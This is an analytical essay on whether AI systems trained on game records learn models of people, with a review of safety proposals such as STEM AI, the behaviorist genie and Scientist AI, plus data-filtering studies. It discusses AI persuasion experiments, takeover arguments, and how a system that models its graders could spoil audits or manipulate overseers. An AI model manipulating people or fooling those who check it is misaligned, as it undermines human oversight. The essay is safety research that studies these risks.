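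General language models are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows the rise in agreement relative to a group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

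| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

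This shows that systems trained on human data can influence people, but it is weaker evidence that they do so through a detailed model of the person they are talking to. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across conditions, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. The advantage over experts therefore seems to come mostly from volume. Still, matching champion debaters at their own pace takes a lot of knowledge about how people argue, and an engine trained only by self-play could not do it because it has no language.

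The AI systems were also following instructions to persuade, so the experiments don't show that they would manipulate anyone unprompted. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Models that might have moral standing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of beings that exist inside a computation. If a very detailed model of a person could feel pain, a system that ran thousands of such models to see how people react to bad news might cause great suffering without anyone noticing. Kumar and Garrabrant think mind crime is more likely in systems that model humans, because a close enough model may share whatever gives humans their moral standing.

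But useful predictions seldom need a model that detailed. The worry applies to simulation in the sense used earlier, and a table of opening moves can predict what people will play without containing anything that could plausibly feel. A very capable system might still simulate people if that gave the best predictions, and it is hard to say how much detail would be too much. Avoiding human models would not remove the danger, since a mind quite unlike ours might also suffer.

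### Predictors that might contain agents

People choose actions for their expected results. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that predicting such an agent's choices can turn into a search through many possible programs, some of which are agents themselves. The search might select a program with aims of its own. They expect this to happen more often in systems that predict human preferences than in other systems, though they think the difference is small.

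In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. In most of these arguments, some part of the imitator takes control of the whole. Cohen and Hutter start from the premise that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let humanity die out if they did. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards good imitation.

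One argument, from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a good imitator of people must be able to plan, because people plan, and that a planner may discover that controlling people is the best means to its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and an account of their effects, and returns only a plan. If the goal were to get computers manufactured, the plan might be a list of emails to send and payments to make. The argument includes no reason why any part of the imitator would send those emails. An imitator also needs to plan only as people do, and human planning is rarely thorough enough to involve taking over the world.

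Another argument concerns an agent inside the network that imitates people well during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter argue that some other part of the network would have to do the imitating, and the agent would only approve the result. "A rock could do that," they write. Training would therefore tend to replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

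The weakest part of their case may be its starting point. Nobody has ever had the power to dominate humanity, so there is no record of what people would do with it. A faithful imitation of someone who suddenly acquired that power might not be safe.

The case also covers only imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models are now also trained to earn rewards, with a KL penalty for departing from a base model that only predicts. They argue that such a penalty doesn't reliably control an agent when its base model is a predictor, so an agent built on a safe imitator may not be safe itself. Diplodocus is tied to human play by the same kind of penalty.

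### What ignorance costs

Shah's main objection, in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, is that developers who keep a system ignorant of people limit what it can do for them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the range of possible behaviours, so singling out one behaviour among a million takes about 20 bits. The most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, and such systems will understand people well, whether or not anyone planned it. A rule such as "prefer plans with few side effects" rules out some disasters but supplies only a few bits.

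Shah saw few circumstances in which developers could realistically avoid models of humans. Either everyone would have to agree not to build the more useful systems, or one developer would have to get so far ahead that its system could stop others from building dangerous AI. In the second case, the system would have to help carry out a plan to change the world without being able to consider how society would respond.

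The 2021 conversation also covered a safety drawback of avoiding human models. Developers can train a system on its results alone, or they can also give it feedback on its reasoning. Feedback on reasoning helps them catch a system that gets good results in a dangerous way, but it also teaches the system how its overseers think. Shah guessed that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made up the number. In a system for sales or marketing, it might add 1%, because the task already involves so much information about people. Shah had not appreciated this point when the conversation began, and he partly changed his mind.

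A developer who wants to keep human information out must therefore give up much of the human oversight of the system's reasoning. Garrabrant accepted that this is also dangerous, because a system that has to use something like evolution to discover how to reason may end up reasoning in ways nobody understands. He considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah thought the route with human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to succeed. He also expected a system's ignorance of humans to protect people only up to a point, because a system far more intelligent than humans that sought more resources would have a reason to study the world, including the people in it. But he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

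### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design based on this idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal states, to make sure that it isn't modeling anything outside its sandbox. AlphaZero shows that training without human data can work in board games, but STEM AI would have to handle much broader problems.

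Hubinger hopes that a network that does not model humans would be far less able to trick people. He also hopes it would be less likely to become an agent, since modelling agents may encourage a network to become one. A network limited to technical problems could still be profitable, because progress on protein folding, nanotechnology or major diseases could be worth more than anything other kinds of advanced AI would produce.

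He has considerable doubts about the design. He expects that the best possible solvers of STEM problems would have goals that conflict with those of humans, so the design relies on training and transparency tools to prevent such goals in practice. The sandbox is not enough on its own, because a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still create another model that thinks about other things.

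STEM AI is also the only one of Hubinger's eleven proposals that couldn't help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, because that work involves thinking about people. Its discoveries might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it safer. He suggests that developers could use it to develop technologies that might help, such as emulating a whole human brain on a computer, but he doubts whether this would work.

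### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes Yudkowsky's proposal to restrict how a system thinks instead of what it learns from. A behaviorist genie is an AI that models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about mental states. Such a system could presumably know that people walk to the nearest station, but it couldn't reason about what a particular passenger believes. The limits would also cover its models of its programmers, other AIs and distant civilisations.

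The hope is that an AI system that avoids modeling humans could still understand materials and technology well enough to do something of great importance, with less risk of manipulation or mind crime. Such a system would be difficult to build because it would need a reliable way to notice every attempt to model humans or things humans have affected, which include most of what surrounds us. In one version, human monitors approve each new subject the system thinks about, but they would struggle to keep up if it tried to open a new one every second. The restriction would also block some obvious ways of teaching the system what people value.

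Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the idea of avoiding models of humans too unlikely to deserve much attention. In a comment on Arbital, he doubted that developers would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that people could control until it started thinking about them. He thought a weakness like that would suggest a deeper fault, which would probably cause trouble some other way.

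### Information about people leaks in

Both designs depend on keeping people out of either the training data or the system's thinking. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that this is difficult even for abstract tasks, because puzzles contain information about whoever made them, especially puzzles that stand in for problems people care about. A collection of mathematics exercises, for instance, shows which notation its writers found natural and which steps they thought worth explaining. Karvonen's network learned to distinguish strong play from weak even though chess records contain little besides moves.

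In 2021 Christiano examined a related plan for systems that people train to answer questions by grading the answers. Such a system may learn to answer honestly or to predict what a person would say, and both get the same grades wherever the graders are right. If the system knows very little about people, predicting them is harder, so honesty might be the easier of the two to learn.

Christiano doubted that the system would stay ignorant of people. The things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them, and the graded answers give the system more evidence. He called the plan "security through obscurity", a term for protecting something by hiding how it works instead of making it hard to break. The plan works only if a fixed set of facts stays hidden from a system that keeps getting better at inference.

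It would also be hard to check whether the hiding had worked. A developer could train a second network to extract facts about people from the first network's internal states, and penalise the first whenever the second succeeded. But if the second network had already learned those facts elsewhere, its success wouldn't show that they came from the first. With an ordinary secret, such as a password, the developer could avoid this problem by changing the secret between training runs, but facts about people can't be changed that way.

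Christiano thought that moderate leakage might be harmless, and he was willing to return to the plan if other approaches failed. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much leakage is dangerous. A few traces of the authors in a set of exercises provide far less psychological knowledge than manipulation requires, but a more capable system could infer more from the same traces.

### Removing goals instead of knowledge

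Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their Scientist AI would know about people but have no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with estimates of probability. Training would teach it to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. They argue that a system can model agents without being an agent, just as a scientist can study a virus without being infectious.

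One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the risk was too high. Judging some harms, such as whether a message would frighten its recipient, requires knowledge of people that STEM AI would lack.

The main disagreement between the two approaches is whether knowledge of people is dangerous in a system with no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues think it needn't be, and they put much of their effort into preventing goals from emerging. If one emerged anyway, the Scientist AI would already know enough about people to manipulate them, while a STEM AI would first have to learn about them. A person could also misuse the knowledge, for example by asking a Scientist AI which arguments would sway a particular voter and then using them.

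## Does predicting game moves count as modelling humans for safety?

The broad definition in *Thoughts on Human Models* covers both Maia and a table of how often Lichess players chose each opening move. The dangers that worry Kumar and Garrabrant include manipulation and uninformative audits, but a table of openings poses neither. Fitting the definition therefore doesn't determine which of these dangers a player model poses.

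### Four questions to ask of a player model

Maia predicts moves on a board. A model could instead represent what a player believes and wants. It could then predict that a player who has overlooked a threat will be surprised by it, and that a whispered warning would change the player's move.

Another question is how far the model generalises. It may work only for the game and the kind of player it learned from, or it may also predict what the same people do at work or in an argument.

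It also matters whether an optimiser uses the model, and whether it does so to help people or to work against them. An optimiser is any process that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, such as a tree search. A forecast that someone will fall for a trick does no harm until something uses it to choose actions.

The last question is whether the model contains information about the people who would check the system. In the transit example, the danger came from information about the developers. Information about other people would have mattered only to the extent that the developers resemble them.

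How widely a model of people applies does not determine how dangerous it is. A con artist's notes on one victim apply to nobody else but are dangerous to that victim, while a census covers everyone and is dangerous to very few people.

| System | What its player model is about | How far it reaches | What an optimiser does with it | Information about its checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play engine | its own choice of moves | chess | its search plays against an opponent like itself | none |
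| Maia | moves that people of a given rating choose | chess, mostly on Lichess | nothing, until someone adds a search | what club players overlook on a board |
| Player-identifying network | habits that distinguish players | chess, including players it never trained on | nothing, though a person could use it to unmask an account | the identity of a checker who plays online |
| Cicero | orders, intentions and replies to messages | Diplomacy | its planner uses it to win allies and to attack | how players react to messages |
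| General language model that also plays chess | almost anything people write about | most subjects | depends on its training and instructions | a great deal, including published ways of testing AI |

Move-matching accuracy does not capture these differences. GPT-3.5 and Maia-2 had similar scores on the shared test set, but only GPT-3.5 could also write to the player.

Maia's entry in the last column depends on what people are evaluating. Suppose a company trains a chess adviser by asking 1500-rated players to grade its suggestions. If the adviser could consult Maia, it could search for losing moves that such players would like, such as the tempting pawn move b6. Maia models the graders in this task, so their approval would be much weaker evidence that a suggestion is good. If engineers were grading bridge designs instead, Maia would contain no information about how they judge.

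### The case for yes and the case for no

The argument for counting it is that these networks learn facts about players' minds, such as skill, error and hesitation, without being explicitly trained to. Karvonen's network learned to gauge players' strength without ever receiving a rating. Training on human choices in any field creates the same pressure to model the people who made them. A safety plan therefore can't assume that chess data will teach a system nothing about people.

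The argument against counting it is that a network trained on game records learns about skill only as it affects moves. In psychology, skill is connected to practice, memory and pride, so people who understand it can use it to predict how someone will behave after a defeat or in a job interview. In Karvonen's network, the strength direction shifts the probabilities of moves, and nothing in training connected it to anything else. Even in chess, the network's resemblance to a human mind may be shallow, since Maia-2 can predict a beginner's blunder while its internal states still encode the threat the beginner misses.

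The yes side is right about what the network's model of a player contains, and the no side is right about how widely it applies. They disagree about whether a summary of someone's behaviour in one narrow setting is general knowledge about people, or could easily become it.

### Three imaginary predictors

A network trained on every chess game ever played, with names, dates and clock times, could use the names to link each player's games. It would then predict moves better if it represented how people play late at night or after three losses in a row. That representation would closely resemble a variable for fatigue or frustration. With enough data, the network might also capture general limits of human thought, such as how far ahead people look when they have a minute to decide.

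As far as content goes, this supports answering yes. But the variable for frustration would lead only to hasty attacks, because the network has no other behaviour to connect it to. Training on more games of the same kind would make the variable more exact but wouldn't connect it to other behaviour. The remaining risk is that someone later trains the same network on emails and it needs fewer of them to learn about frustrated people than a new network would, which nobody has tested.

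If the training data also included the messages players typed to each other during games, the network would gain by learning what they mean, since a message like "My phone is about to die" predicts hurried moves. If it also had to predict the messages, it would need to learn how people boast, apologise and taunt each other. A rule that admits only chess data would still allow these records. Yet people who answer no to this section's question would have lost their main argument, because the network could now connect frustration on the board to what frustrated people write. Cicero's training data did include players' messages.

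The last predictor has to set traps for a named opponent. Suppose a quiet move leaves the engine with a 60% chance of winning whatever the reply. A trap leaves it with 90% if the opponent takes the bait and 30% if not. If the opponent takes the bait with probability p, the trap is worth

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)

which exceeds 0.60 when p is above one half. A network for players of the opponent's rating might give p = 0.45, so the trap is worth 0.57 and the engine plays the quiet move. A copy fine-tuned on the opponent's own games might give p = 0.65, which makes the trap worth 0.69. The engine then sets the trap because of information about this one person.

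The predictor itself hasn't changed. A few lines of code that multiply its probabilities by winning chances have turned a forecast into a means of attack. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them, but only within the range of the model. The same few lines could not choose a misleading email, because Maia gives no probabilities for how people answer emails. (The opponent has also agreed to a game in which traps are fair.)

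### Engines that suit a weaker partner

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines that do this calculation, mainly to help a weak partner, played by the Maia network for 1100-rated players. In the tag-team format, a coin flip before every move decides whether the strong engine or Maia plays it, and the two can't confer. In hand and brain, which people also play, the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia decides which piece of that type to move and where. The opposing team was Leela, whose rating the researchers estimated at about 3050, with its own copy of Maia.

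The researchers tried three designs. The tree engine adds a tree search to Maia's own network, so its search models every player as Maia. The look-ahead engine uses Maia to predict the weak players' moves and picks the move with the highest average winning chance, looking two moves ahead in the tag-team format. The retrained engine is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams. In the table, a draw counts as half a win, and the last column is for the tag-team versions.

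| Strong engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree engine | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead engine | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained engine | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three engines beat Leela when both sides had weak partners, although each loses heavily to Leela on its own. They gained by taking into account what the weak players would do. The last row shows that being weak and similar to the partner doesn't explain the result.

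They gained both by helping their partner and by tricking the other team's Maia. To separate the two effects, Hamade and colleagues built two variants of the look-ahead engine. One considered only the opponents' next move, so it could gain only by provoking errors, and it scored 62.5%. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it could gain only by leaving its partner in a good position, and it scored 57.0%. Both variants use the same model of an 1100-rated player, so inspecting a player model can't show whether it is used to help people or to exploit them, which depends on the optimiser's calculation.

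The experiments also show that the model has to be specific to the player. For two individual players, a look-ahead engine that used the 1900 Maia network scored 57% and 53%, and one that used a copy of the player scored 68% and 66.5%. With 23 other copies of real players, an engine that used the nearest general Maia network had a median score of 53.3%. When the weak partners were a cut-down Stockfish of about the same strength as Maia, the engine built for Maia scored only 44%. Its model of how club players go wrong was of no use with a player that makes different mistakes.

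No people took part in these games. Maia plays the weak partner and also supplies the predictions, so the results show what the engines gain when their model of the partner is exact or nearly exact. The individual copies make the setup somewhat more realistic, but real partners would be harder to predict.

In the study of mixed teams mentioned earlier, Shoresh and Loewenstein also trained a manager, a network that chooses between Maia's move and Leela's when they disagree. The manager received only the board position and learned from the results of games. When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, the team scored 54%, compared with 40% for Maia alone and 50% with the best Stockfish manager. The manager did not help once Leela was much stronger. By working with an imitation of a human player, it learned something about where a humanlike player can be relied on, without being given any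 human games.

### Engines tuned to beat people from a handicap

In odds chess, one side starts without a piece. Ordinary engines play that side poorly because they score each move against the best replies. Every move therefore scores as losing, and the scores do little to favour moves that are hard to refute.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how Leela's search treats the opponent. When the opponent is to move, the search begins normally, but after a set number of visits it fixes the share each reply has received and keeps sampling replies in those proportions. For example, if the natural capture received seven of the first ten visits, the search keeps sampling that capture 70% of the time, even if a deeper look shows that the capture loses. The engine therefore favours positions in which the right reply isn't obvious.

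The table shows how often each search won against a fixed opponent when Leela started without its queen.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, more calculation eventually hurts, because the engine plans for defences that the opponent won't find. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

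Leela's developers also used a setting called contempt, and later trained networks for particular handicaps, which proved much stronger, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a developer's account. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that contempt works in odds games because keeping up the tension matters far more than playing the best moves. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes networks trained further on games against an engine that emulates strong human play. One of them started without a knight against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, lost 2 and drew 2.

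The results since then are striking, though they come from the developers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a prize for the first titled player to win more games than they lost at fast chess against a Leela that gives up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. In fast games against top grandmasters at the same odds, its performance rating was 2909. Its performance was about 600 points lower in the slow games, as one would expect if the engine profits mostly from replies that people don't have time to work out.

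Lichess describes the odds bot as "constantly trying to exploit human play" and gives the example of a knight that retreats to avoid an exchange, even though the retreat is objectively a worse move. This description fits the bot's results better than its mechanism, because the opponent model in Joshi's search comes from the engine's own initial assessments, not from human games. It represents a player who sees less than the engine does, which is true of every human player. Information about people may still enter through the practice opponent that Marcogio9 describes, or when the developers choose networks and settings after watching how the bots do against people.

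### The domain-restriction argument, premise by premise

Someone who hopes to keep a system ignorant of people by training it on a narrow field might argue as follows.

1. A system learns about people only from data that carry information about people.
2. Data from a narrow technical field carry no such information, or too little to matter.
3. A system that has no information about people after training stays that way in use.
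4. A system without information about people can't manipulate them or exploit their judgement.
5. Therefore, a system trained on a narrow technical field can't manipulate its overseers.

The first premise is nearly true by definition if "data" includes everything that shapes the system. Shoresh and Loewenstein's manager learned about a humanlike partner from wins and losses, so a developer who checks only the training files would miss some of what the system learns from.

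The second premise fails for human-made data. Chess is narrow and technical, yet from its records Karvonen's network learned about players' strength, Allie about their hesitation and the player-identifying network about their individual habits. This depends on the prediction target rather than the field. A network trained to predict human moves benefits from learning anything that influences the players' choices. When the target is Stockfish's evaluations instead, as in the work of Ruoss and colleagues, the players' strength is no longer useful, although the positions still come from human games. The same distinction applies in other fields. Mathematics exercises reflect their writers' choices throughout, while the light from a star doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, even though people chose where to point the telescope.

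Records of moves plausibly contain too little information about people to matter for safety, since they show what people overlook on a board and not what persuades them. This is much less plausible if the records include conversation, even if the conversation is about chess.

The third premise fails for any system that people use, because people supply the system's inputs. A language model can pick up facts from its prompt, and a chess program that receives an opponent's past games as input can adapt to that opponent without further training. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict the system's inputs for as long as it runs.

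The fourth premise is too strong, as odds chess shows. Joshi's search uses no human games, but it still finds positions that people misjudge. Trial and error can exploit human mistakes too, just as bacteria evolve drug resistance without a model of chemists. If overseers reward a system whenever they approve of its work, training can find designs that fool them, even though the system started with no knowledge of overseers. Repeated debugging, described earlier, creates a weaker form of this selection pressure. Not knowing about humans makes such failures rarer and cruder, which is useful, but it doesn't rule them out.

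A weaker argument still holds. If a system isn't trained to predict people's choices and doesn't receive them as feedback or input, it will have little information about people and will be less able to manipulate them deliberately. This describes AlphaZero fairly well, but the argument hardly depends on the data being about a narrow field. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives a better example than chess records, an AI trained in a program-generated virtual world.

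### Withholding knowledge from language models

The closest large test of keeping knowledge out of a network comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents on dual-use biology, meaning research that could also help someone make a weapon. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The strict version deleted every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless.

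On questions about the withheld material that listed no answer choices, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge showed no clear loss. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models answered well when the test supplied a passage containing the answer, so they could still use knowledge they had not stored. This is the weakness in the third premise above.

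The newer *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is more encouraging about scale. Filtering became more effective as its models grew, although even the largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, was small by current standards. The study removed medical knowledge by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth.

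Facts about people would be much harder to remove than the dangerous biology, which was in a small share of the documents and could be found by telltale words. Human habits appear in almost everything people write. Even a physics textbook gives extra space to the steps that students get wrong. If a filter deleted the names, ratings and clock times from a chess archive, the players' strength would still be evident in the moves, which were all that Karvonen's network received. Deleting the blunders would help, but the remaining moves would still be choices that some players make and others don't.

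This fits a hypothesis from O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness, which don't require precise knowledge. Much of what a manipulator needs to know is common and imprecise, for instance that people trust confident speakers and agree to things when they are tired. But some of it is precise, such as how a particular team tests its AI systems. Those details might fill only a few hundred documents, which a filter could plausibly remove. Withholding may therefore be most practical for the last of the four questions, about the people who check the system.

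Models can infer even precise facts from indirect evidence in their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and other cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres from it. No single document identified the city, but the model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer questions about its food. The model had learned about Paris earlier and only had to recognise it, so this is not quite the same as discovering a withheld fact. The inference was also unreliable, especially for smaller models. A system with no concept of an overseer would find it harder to infer that one exists, but it might have many more hints.

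### Experiments that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the worry about audits directly with existing tools. They would ask 1500-rated players to approve or reject chess moves suggested by two programs, both of which earn points only for approval. One program could consult Maia and the other only a self-play engine. If the share of approved moves that are blunders is much higher for the program with Maia, a player model trained only on chess is enough to spoil an audit of chess advice. Repeating the test with judges rated 2200 would show whether information about one group of judges helps to fool another. The same volunteers could also partner with Hamade and colleagues' engines, which have not yet played with people.

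A different test is needed to find out whether a network trained on human chess moves has learned anything about people that applies outside chess. Monroe and colleagues trained the same network design on human moves and on engine search. A researcher could freeze both networks, connect them to a game neither was trained on, such as draughts, and train a small new output layer on a few thousand human games. If the network trained on human moves predicted the draughts players better, it would have learned something about human choice that isn't specific to chess. The engine-trained network is a useful comparison because general skill with board games might also help. A preference for captures could also carry over, so success in draughts alone would be weak evidence about people in general.

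The boldest version would test whether style vectors predict choices outside games. Suppose 1,000 Lichess players, each with a style vector of the kind that Omi and colleagues fitted, took part in a study where they chose between safe and risky payments, or between money now and more money later. The researchers would fit a model that predicts those choices from the vectors, and compare it with one that uses only rating, age and preferred time limit. If the vectors improved the predictions, chess records would contain information about how a person makes other decisions, and anyone with a few hundred labelled examples could extract it. The chess network itself would still contain no link between its vectors and money, so we would learn more about what people could do with such a network than about what it could do alone. A negative result would not rule out a weak link, because with 1,000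 volunteers chance alone produces correlations of about 0.03. The study could detect a correlation of 0.1 but might well miss one of 0.03.
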